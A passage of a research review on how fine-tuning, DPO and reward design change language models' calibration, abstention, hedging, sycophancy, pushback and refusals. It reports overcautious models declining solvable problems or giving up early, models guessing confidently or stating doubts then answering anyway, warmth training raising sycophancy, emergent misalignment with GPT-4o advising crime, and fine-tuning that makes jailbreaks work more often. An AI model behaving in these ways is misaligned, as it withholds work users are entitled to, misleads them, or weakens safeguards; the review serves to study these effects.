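| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers | 82.0% | 3.4 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade the reliability of confidence, but their results are mixed. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both methods. They attribute this to better accuracy, which could explain most of the fall. Under DPO, the model became slightly worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and much worse on school mathematics, where AUROC dropped from 0.77 to 0.63. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much that earlier training had harmed calibration.

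Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever a language model's confidence is below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could express intermediate degrees of doubt, and the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%.

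In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own answers flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and 44.7% or 46.3% afterwards, depending on the kind of reasoning the training pairs taught. The trained models were also more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

Preference training doesn't always make a model less willing to admit ignorance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. It counts any response that avoids a definite answer as abstention, even a partial answer with caveats. The paper tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. On most kinds of unanswerable question, the model tended to abstain more after learning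 from example answers, and more again after preference training (DPO). The exception was questions with missing details, like the one about the dog, where it abstained less after training, with a sharp drop in the first stage.

The effect of DPO presumably depends on which answers the pairs favor. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses DPO to improve calibration. Both answers in a pair make the same claims, but the preferred one states lower confidence in the false claims and higher confidence in the true ones. The researchers chose DPO for this step because reinforcement learning compares whole answers, whose scores differ mostly because their claims differ. Pairs that always favor the unhedged answer could worsen calibration, but none of these experiments tested such pairs.

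### From an estimate to words

A model's wording may convey the wrong level of confidence even when its internal estimate is good. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked people to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded. They trained a small model to predict such ratings and used it to score the ordinary wording of several language models. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when unsure.

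| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5 mini | 48 | 34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT‑OSS 120B | 66 | 63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 235B | 30 | 19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Without the instruction, the wording of GPT‑OSS and Qwen3 had almost no relation to whether their answers were right, so deleting their hedges would have removed little useful information. The instruction made Qwen3's wording much more informative, so Qwen3 had relevant information that it normally left out. Deleting GPT‑5 mini's hedges would have removed more information. Its AUROC was 0.76, but that figure counts an outright "I don't know" as zero confidence, so some of the information is in its abstentions.

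In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how language models put probabilities into words. They gave nine models, including GPT‑5.4, a set of probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system and had them pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models also picked from another seven phrases to describe how uncertain the forecast itself was. They usually picked the same phrase for the same input, but they often chose a weaker phrase for a higher value, especially when describing the uncertainty. Giving them the exact summary figures did not solve the problem. They then had nothing left to estimate, so the remaining errors came from turning numbers into words.

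### When a guess pays

Training can discourage abstention even if no rater objects to it. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with four choices each. It can answer 60 correctly and can only guess at the other 40. It scores 60 if it declines those 40 and about 70 if it guesses, because about 10 guesses will be right by luck. But guessing also produces about 30 false statements.

According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks work this way. "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right is the better choice. Kalai and colleagues suggest penalizing confident errors more than abstentions. If each wrong answer lost one point, the guesser in the example would score 40 and the honest model would still score 60.

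Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied its effect on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 and any other response earned 0, including "I don't know", which every prompt offered as an option. The training was not preference optimization and did not target caution.

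Abstention on unanswerable questions nevertheless fell in all four models, by more than 80% in some cases. Qwen2.5‑7B‑Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 8% afterwards. In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The original problem says the numbers start at 1, but the unanswerable version omits this, so it has no single answer. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

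Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the two kinds of training. Its solvable problems come from a 2023 American competition, on which accuracy generally fell the most.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined, standard training | With 10% unanswerable | Solvable problems solved, standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
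|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

In the three larger models, adding unanswerable problems did much more than reverse the loss. The training also carried over to factual questions with no known answer, such as where all the aliens are. Qwen2.5‑7B‑Instruct declined 99% of these questions, up from 9%. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data.

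Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in Tülu 3. The model abstained less after its last stage of training, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. They also found that two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the versions they came from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects this kind of training focuses on. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

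The reasoning models often wrote down their doubts and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that such models can recognize that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. This suggests that much of the loss comes from how models decide whether to answer, rather than how they judge whether a question is answerable. The written doubts were not always useful, though. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted them as abstentions, the models also appeared to abstain on more questions that had answers.

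### Whether instructions can restore abstention

Adding an instruction takes much less work than new training. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing the situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without many more needless abstentions.

Less detailed instructions have done worse. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models, including GPT‑4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. On harder science questions, some models did respond to the penalty. GPT‑4o abstained on 5% of them without a penalty and on 21% with a 100-point penalty. In one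 mathematics problem with missing information, DeepSeek‑V3 worked out that "I don't know" was the safest reply, wrote it down, and then gave a wrong number. These models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may respond better.

Harish Gupta's *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* tested a wider range of inadequate requests. Its 400 prompts were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical, so the right response was to ask a question, decline or defer. Four models from different companies produced substantive content in 58.0% to 98.8% of cases. A system prompt telling the models to ask for clarification lowered the rate in only one of them, GPT‑4.1 mini.

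Claude Haiku 4.5 at first seemed to refuse too often, with long runs of refusals on ambiguous prompts. The runs came from putting the prompts one after another in the same conversation, and they disappeared when Gupta gave each prompt its own session. Other tests of abstention should avoid sharing a conversation between prompts.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers can also repair the reward itself. In RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. Write $c=1$ if the answer is right and $c=0$ if it is wrong. The reward combines correctness with a penalty for miscalibration, the squared gap between $q$ and $c$:

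$$r=c-(q-c)^2$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the penalty is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.41 for stating 90% and 0.25 for stating 50%. If it has a 95% chance, the average penalty is 0.25 for stating 50% and about 0.05 for stating 95%.

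The reward therefore also penalizes needless doubt, so a model has no reason to hedge everything. RLCR does attach a confidence score to every answer, which is unnecessary when the 99% follows a simple fact like the number of days in a leap year. A developer could avoid this by showing the score only when it is low.

### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues instead train the decision to abstain, with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. Answering with a chance $p$ of being right therefore earns on average

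$$p-\lambda(1-p)=(1+\lambda)p-\lambda,$$

which is more than the zero for abstaining only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses ten times as many, its confidence should be at least 91%. If wrong answers carry no penalty ($\lambda=0$), as in ordinary training that rewards only correct answers, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

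The researchers trained separate versions of Qwen3.5‑4B with different penalties and tested them on 2,538 hard mathematics problems. The last column estimates the share of added "I don't know" responses that replaced a right answer, by dividing the drop in right answers by the rise in "I don't know" responses.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Break-even confidence | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Added abstentions that replaced a right answer |
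|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 33% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 52% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 75% |

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the model nearly halved its errors and lost less than one percentage point of right answers. With a penalty of 10, about three quarters of the added abstentions replaced an answer that would have been right. Whether those abstentions were needless depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should withhold any answer it is less than 91% certain of. The same abstentions would be overcautious where a wrong answer does little harm, as in a pub quiz.

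A chatbot gets both high-stakes and low-stakes questions, so its developer would want one model that adjusts its caution to suit each. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. With a single fixed penalty, a general chatbot would tend to be too bold about medicine or too timid about trivia.

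RLCR is more flexible here, since each reader can decide how much confidence is enough. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two methods by making an RLCR model abstain whenever its stated confidence was below the break-even point. At a penalty of 1, the two methods had similar results, and RLCR got 87.3% of the problems right and 7.4% wrong. At a penalty of 10, RLCR declined 54.7% of the problems and got only 42.7% right, with about as many errors as Reinforced Hesitation. It withheld many right answers because their stated confidence was below the break-even point of 91%. Mohamadi and colleagues developed the rival method, but their comparison points to a weakness of relying on stated confidence, which is that small errors in it can cause many needless abstentions when the threshold is high.

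### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

The third repair trains a model to match its wording to its confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten of a model's answers to each of 5,654 factual questions. For each answer, they took the share of the others that did not contradict it as the model's confidence. They then added a phrase to match that confidence, based on research into how people understand such phrases. A share of 40% to 55% became "possible", 80% to 90% became "very likely", and anything above 90% became "certain". They fine-tuned the model on the resulting answers.

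To test the result, the researchers scored how closely an answer's wording matched the model's consistency. A perfect match would score 1, and hedges unrelated to consistency would score 0.5. OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when told to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model scored almost as well on two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

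This method shouldn't teach a model to doubt what it knows, because it gives consistent answers confident wording. But the trained model writes "It is certain that" before facts it could simply state. A developer could leave such phrases off the most consistent answers, and readers would lose no information as long as the less consistent ones still had hedges.

The more serious limitation is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times, it will learn to call that answer certain. Eikema and colleagues aim only to make the model report its internal estimate faithfully, so their method can restore hedges that training has removed from the wording but can't correct an estimate that training has distorted.

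### Models that decline questions they can answer

Rewarding abstention can also make a model decline too often. In Shi and colleagues' training, suppose the model assigns probability $u$ to a problem being unanswerable and would solve it with probability $p$ if it has an answer. Attempting it earns $(1-u)p$ on average, and "I don't know" earns $u$. To maximize its reward when 10% of the problems are unanswerable and it can't tell which, the model should decline every problem with $p$ below about 11%. If half are unanswerable, it should decline everything.

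In practice, models can partly tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, so the effect is weaker. Still, when unanswerable problems rose from none to half of the data, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Wrong answers could also have lowered accuracy, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from needless abstention.

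Mislabeled data may add to the problem. OpenAI's o3‑mini wrote the versions meant to be unanswerable, but two of the researchers checked a sample and found that only 87% were. For the rest, training rewarded the model for declining answerable problems. The 99% abstention rate on factual questions comes from a test with no answerable questions, so it doesn't measure needless abstention.

Mohamadi and colleagues observed the failure directly in logic puzzles where the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. A small model trained with a penalty of 1 cut its wrong answers from about 15% to below 2% while declining about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, and a developer who stopped then would have had a nearly useless model. The rate later fell back to about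 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle.

The model trained with a penalty of 10 was plainly over-cautious on one puzzle, declining it in 72% of attempts even though the model trained without a penalty solved it every time. The penalized model also answered "I don't know" on every attempt at another puzzle, which the unpenalized model solved 87.5% of the time. Declining was more defensible there, because 87.5% is below the 91% accuracy required under that penalty.

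The models sometimes abstained before reaching the limit of their ability. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, the model cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". Sometimes it had followed the right line of reasoning and stopped one step before the solution. The training also penalized answers that ran past a length limit, so giving up early was partly a sensible response to the rules. But a user who reads "I don't know" can't tell whether the model was unable to find the answer or gave up early.

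## How training a manner of speaking spreads to other behavior

Training a model to drop reassurance, disclaimers or hedges may change its judgment, even if developers see this as only a change of tone. Tone and judgment often go together in the human writing that models learn from. Someone who wants to comfort a friend, for example, may soften bad news or let a mistake pass. A model trained to sound comforting could pick up the same habits, and one trained to sound brisk and sure of itself could pick up different ones.

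### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training for warmth affects five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT‑4o. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT‑4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in the voice of a close, supportive friend, with instructions to keep every fact and add little text. They included some refusals, since leaving them out might have taught the models to refuse less. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

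The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of test questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The gap widened to 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. The gap widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, even if they stated no belief.

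A model trained to be warm could still hedge while making a false story sound like an open question. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example from Mistral Small. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm model replied that many people believe he escaped, and that there was "no definitive proof" but declassified documents supported the idea.

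The researchers checked whether fine-tuning had simply damaged the models. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused about as many of the harmful requests in AdvBench as the originals, so a developer who ran only these standard tests would have seen little wrong. The warm models' replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, the average increase in errors was still 7.0 points.

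AdvBench consists of blatantly harmful requests, so it may miss changes in milder forms of caution. In the earlier version, the researchers also counted how often the models declined the factual questions. Of 14,000 medical prompts, Llama 70B declined 633 before warmth training and 50 afterwards, and Llama 8B declined 708 before and 56 afterwards. GPT‑4o hardly changed, while Mistral Small and Qwen 32B declined somewhat more often. The exam questions have right answers, so many of the refusals that disappeared may have been needless. The count may also have missed some refusals after training, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", which a friendly refusal might avoid.

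### Training models to sound colder

Fine-tuning on almost any new data might have made the models less accurate. To rule this out, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across conditions, these "cold" models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. The table shows the share of right answers for two of the models, averaged over the four test sets.

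| User's message | Llama 70B: original | Warm | Cold | Qwen 32B: original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78% | 74% | 85% | 83% | 73% | 81% |
| Question and a wrong belief | 72% | 67% | 78% | 79% | 66% | 79% |
| Question, a wrong belief and sadness | 72% | 62% | 76% | 77% | 49% | 77% |

This is good news for developers who want to remove emotional filler. The instructions for the cold rewrites were to remove reassurance, encouragement and validation of feelings, which would have included GPT‑5.2 Instant telling a lonely user that they were not broken. Training on these rewrites did little harm to accuracy and made Llama 70B more accurate.

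The result is much weaker evidence about hedges and disclaimers. The instructions mentioned neither and required the rewrites to keep all factual details, so informative caveats probably remained in the training data. The tests also marked each answer as right or wrong without measuring how confident it sounded, so a cold model's score would have stayed the same even if it had begun to state its unreliable answers as confidently as its reliable ones.

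Cold training also changed some kinds of caution. Llama 70B declined 710 medical prompts after cold training, up slightly from 633. On the disinformation questions, where the researchers counted a refusal as correct, it declined 6 of 2,675 prompts, down from 67.

### Asking for a style instead of training it

A developer can also request a tone in the system prompt, without changing the model's weights. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth this way, the effects were smaller and less consistent. With the warm prompt, Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 83%. When users expressed both sadness and a wrong belief, the prompt lowered its accuracy from 72% to 68% and Qwen 32B's from 77% to 67%.

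Asking a model to be concise can also make its replies seem less expert and less helpful. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave three models instructions such as "be concise" or "be polite" and had one of the three, Qwen3 8B, compare each reply with one written without the instruction. It judged the concise reply more expert in 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in 23.2%. When Llama 3 8B was asked to be expert as well as concise, the share of its replies judged more expert rose from 28% to 71%, but the share judged more concise fell from 81% to 48%.

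These are the impressions of a single model, which had written some of the replies itself, and they don't establish that the concise replies were less accurate or left out anything important. They do suggest that if judges associate length with expertise, removing filler may lower a model's ratings even when readers lose no information.

### Training on harmless tasks

The effect of harmless training may also depend on the training method. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used six methods to train models on the same tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They then tried five jailbreaks on the models, one of which told the model to begin its reply with "Sure, I am happy to help!"

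With up to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of method made little difference to how often the jailbreaks worked. At 200,000 tokens and above, the results diverged. Jailbreaks became more effective against models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or DPO, and the increase was much smaller with some other methods. One of these was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

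$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}}-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is similar to DPO's loss and rewards a wider gap between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The first term rewards making the preferred answer more likely, which DPO does not do directly. Razin and colleagues had also found that adding such a term to DPO prevented a sharp drop in refusals.

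ORPO's resistance to jailbreaks came with weaker performance in mathematics. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained with ORPO on 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, jailbreaks worked 8.7% of the time and the model solved 60.0% of the problems. With another method, inoculation prompting, jailbreaks worked 9.3% of the time and the model solved 73.5% of the problems. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, so that the model associates the behavior with being asked for it.

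Longer training also led some models to answer personality questions in ways more typical of narcissism, psychopathy or a manipulative character. This happened with ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting at 400,000 training tokens or more, but not with ORPO or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Scores for truthfulness, sycophancy and toxicity stayed fairly stable with most methods.

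The ranking of the methods is less certain than the effect of longer training. Averaged over all training lengths, jailbreaks on the law task succeeded between 11.8% and 12.3% of the time for every method. On mathematics, they succeeded most often with the penalty for moving away, at 11.5% on average, although Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that this penalty limits the damage. The comparison was also uneven, because the rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones. DPO training therefore included explicit information about safety that ordinary fine-tuning lacked, yet its models still became easier to jailbreak.

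None of the six methods aimed to change tone. The main lesson for a developer who uses DPO to remove filler is that a full run may be unsafe even if a short trial run looks safe.

### Warranted and unwarranted pushback

Models sometimes exercise warranted caution by disagreeing with users, as in the Model Spec's warning to the user with the angry email. A model that seldom challenges users will fail to give many such warnings, though it would be tiresome if it challenged everyone.

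In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared language models' replies to Reddit requests for advice with replies that Reddit users had voted up. On 1,280 requests, GPT‑5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took a supportive, reassuring approach in 91% to nearly 100% of replies, compared with 46% of the upvoted replies. Results from OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published a version from each stage of training, suggest that this habit comes largely from the training that follows the base model. The reassuring share was 27% in the base model, 70% after it had learned from example answers, and 78% after DPO.

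The researchers then trained OLMo on the human replies in three ways. To measure the effect, they had one model, which saw no replies, judge whether each situation called for a challenge. Two other models judged whether the reply pushed back without contempt. In the table, $d'$ comes from the same formula as for refusals, with pushback in place of refusal.

| Training | Pushback when warranted | Pushback when unwarranted | $d'$ |
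|---|---|---|---|
| On human replies (three models) | 52.6–55.5% | 11.5–14.5% | 1.1–1.3 |
| On model-written replies with a similar approach | 39.5% | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning for quality | 51.0% | 6.4% | 1.5 |

The models trained on human replies gave the most pushback, both warranted and unwarranted. In a separate test, the model they started from pushed back in 16% of situations that called for it and 1% of those that did not, a $d'$ (a measure of how well it distinguished the two) of about 1.3. Imitating people therefore seems mainly to have made the model more likely to disagree, with little improvement in distinguishing when disagreement was warranted. Some of the change may have been general damage, since one of these models also scored 23 percentage points lower on an instruction-following test.

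The two-stage method in the last row separated the choice of approach from the wording. In the first stage, the model wrote its own replies, some guided by a rationale reconstructed from the human reply, and the researchers kept the one whose approach was closest to the human's. The second stage used reinforcement learning to reward quality. The model then gave almost as much warranted pushback as the imitators and about half as much unwarranted pushback, so warranted and unwarranted pushback need not rise together.

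Training against unwarranted pushback could work the same way in reverse. A developer who rewards a uniformly agreeable tone would probably reduce warranted pushback as well. To preserve it, training would have to include situations in which pushing back earns more reward than agreeing.

OLMo's activations already seemed to contain some of the information needed to choose how to respond. A simple classifier that read them before the model replied identified 75% of the situations that called for a constructive challenge, while the original model offered one in only 5% of those situations. Part of the classifier's success came from simple features of the users' posts, so the model may not have used all this information.

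Kumar and colleagues also asked 159 people with experience of giving advice to rank replies. The participants ranked the two-stage model above the original 49.5% of the time when judging what the user would want now, and 56.3% when judging what would help in the longer term. They also rated its replies as slightly more harmful than the original's, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. A developer that collects only immediate preferences may miss the value of pushback that users would be glad of later.

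### When narrow training changes a model broadly

The most dramatic cases of spread come from narrow fine-tuning, further training on one limited kind of example. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT‑4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to use violence to make money quickly and arguments for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

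In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT‑4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of GPT‑4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers in every subject had effects of this kind, and subtle errors had slightly worse effects than obvious ones. Training on the correct answers did not cause misalignment.

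To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, as Joad and colleagues did for refusals. They compared about two million features before and after training and picked the thousand that had become most active on the test prompts. They strengthened each one in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned copies. They call the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT‑4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

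On this account, a model learns from its original training text to write in the voices of many kinds of characters. Training it on bad advice, which a malicious or reckless character would give, makes that character more likely to appear in its other responses. The change can be easy to undo. A model trained on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers after training on about 200 examples of good behavior.

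On the persona account, the effect of training a model to leave out disclaimers depends on what kind of character its training answers suggest. A good pharmacist states the adult dose without hedging, but someone with poor judgment might do the same. Plain answers fit the pharmacist better if they are correct, and the person with poor judgment better if they are often wrong. This is an extrapolation from experiments on bad advice, and nobody has looked for either character in a model trained to drop its hedges.

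Removing filler resembles training on correct answers as long as the answers are correct, but raters who can't check the facts may choose wrong ones. In the earlier example, where raters chose between a plain and a hedged answer, 192 of the 700 winning plain answers (27%) were wrong. Wang and colleagues found that when they mixed correct and incorrect answers, the degree of misalignment depended on the incorrect share. Ordinary mistakes about when a bridge opened are less sinister than telling people never to see a doctor, so they would probably have a much weaker effect. A developer would still do well to check the facts in its preferred answers before using them to train a more confident tone.

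### How much spread comes from training itself

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets of harmful or otherwise bad answers for *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark released in November 2026. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, using identical settings, because comparing a model trained on bad answers only with the original would not separate the effect of the answers from the effect of training.

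The benchmark measures eight kinds of bad behavior on subjects outside the training data. If $r_0$ is the rate of a behavior before training and $r_1$ the rate afterwards, the score is

$$\Delta=\frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0}.$$

If hallucination (made-up or false claims) rose from 30% of answers to 44%, the score would be 0.2, because the model would have moved a fifth of the way from 30% to the worst possible rate, 100%. The table gives average scores for the four behaviors that the researchers judged against a reference answer.

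| Behavior | After training on bad answers | After training on good answers to the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The average over all four is 0.26 for bad answers and −0.02 for good ones. This suggests that hardly any of the spread comes from training itself. The largest side effect of good answers was a small one on hallucination. In a model that hallucinated 30% of the time, a score of 0.03 would mean an increase of about two percentage points.

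The models differed greatly in how much bad answers changed them. The average over all eight behaviors was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

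The near-zero controls are reassuring about a model's general character, but less so about its refusals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured both. Training on risky financial advice made a Llama model's answers 41 percentage points more self-interested than training on prudent advice did, and prudent advice had no such effect. Yet after training on correct advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 points lower than the unmodified model's. A Qwen model's refusal rate fell by 31 points with reasoning turned off, but with reasoning on, the drop was within the noise.

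*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats these drops as exploratory, since they were not among its planned comparisons. They fit the jailbreak results of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who also trained on harmless material, but fit less well with those of Domingues and colleagues, whose benchmark includes dangerous requests and whose controls barely changed overall. The loss may therefore depend on the model and the training settings. A model without a malicious persona can still fail to refuse what it should.

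### Side effects of steering a persona

Developers can also use persona directions to prevent unwanted traits. In one method, preventative steering, they add the direction for a trait such as sycophancy to the model's activations while training the model on examples of that trait. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to fit the examples. The developers remove the direction after training.

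In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues checked whether this also changes refusals. They trained three models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection, with no steering and with the strongest steering.

| Model | Sycophancy data, no steering | With steering | Hallucination data, no steering | With steering |
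|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination cut harmful compliance by 39 to 85 percentage points, although the models still showed hallucination at 70% or more. The side effect on safety was larger than the intended effect and mostly good, so spread to other behavior can strengthen warranted caution as well as weaken it.

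The effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller and mixed. Llama complied with more HarmBench requests but fewer of XSTest's harmful questions. Qwen2.5 14B's compliance did not change on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. A developer who used only one of these tests could have reached the wrong conclusion. General knowledge scores stayed nearly flat throughout, so checking them would not have revealed the changes in compliance.

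The results without steering may matter more for hedging. All three models complied with far more harmful requests after training on hallucinations than after training on sycophancy. Learning to make up answers may therefore weaken refusals, as Tang and colleagues suggest, and steering may mostly have repaired that damage. If so, training as well as steering would link a model's honesty about what it knows to its caution about harm. But the training answers were false, which is a greater fault than leaving out "probably", and the two datasets may have differed in other ways. Each result also comes from a single run.

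### The missing experiment on hedges

No published experiment appears to have trained out only hedges or disclaimers and then measured both calibration and refusals of harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound cold, which removed emotional filler, but the training data probably kept its caveats. Kim and Kim removed a stock refusal from training answers, rather than a hedge or disclaimer. The experiments on bad advice changed the answers' content as well as their tone.

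The cold control would be a good template for such an experiment. Researchers could start with ordinary conversations and prepare three versions of the replies. The first would omit every hedge and disclaimer. The second would omit only those attached to claims that a fact-checker had confirmed and that the model makes consistently when asked repeatedly. For the third, a model would rephrase the replies but keep every caveat, to show the effect of training alone.

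Besides blatant requests and questions with right or wrong answers, the tests would need to include borderline harmful requests along with similar safe ones, and compare the models' stated confidence with their accuracy. Repeating the tests throughout training would catch losses that appear only in longer runs. If the first version weakened refusals and the third did not, the loss would come from removing the hedges and disclaimers. If all three weakened refusals equally, the loss would come from further training of any kind, and keeping the hedges would not prevent it.

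## What happened when released models were made less cautious

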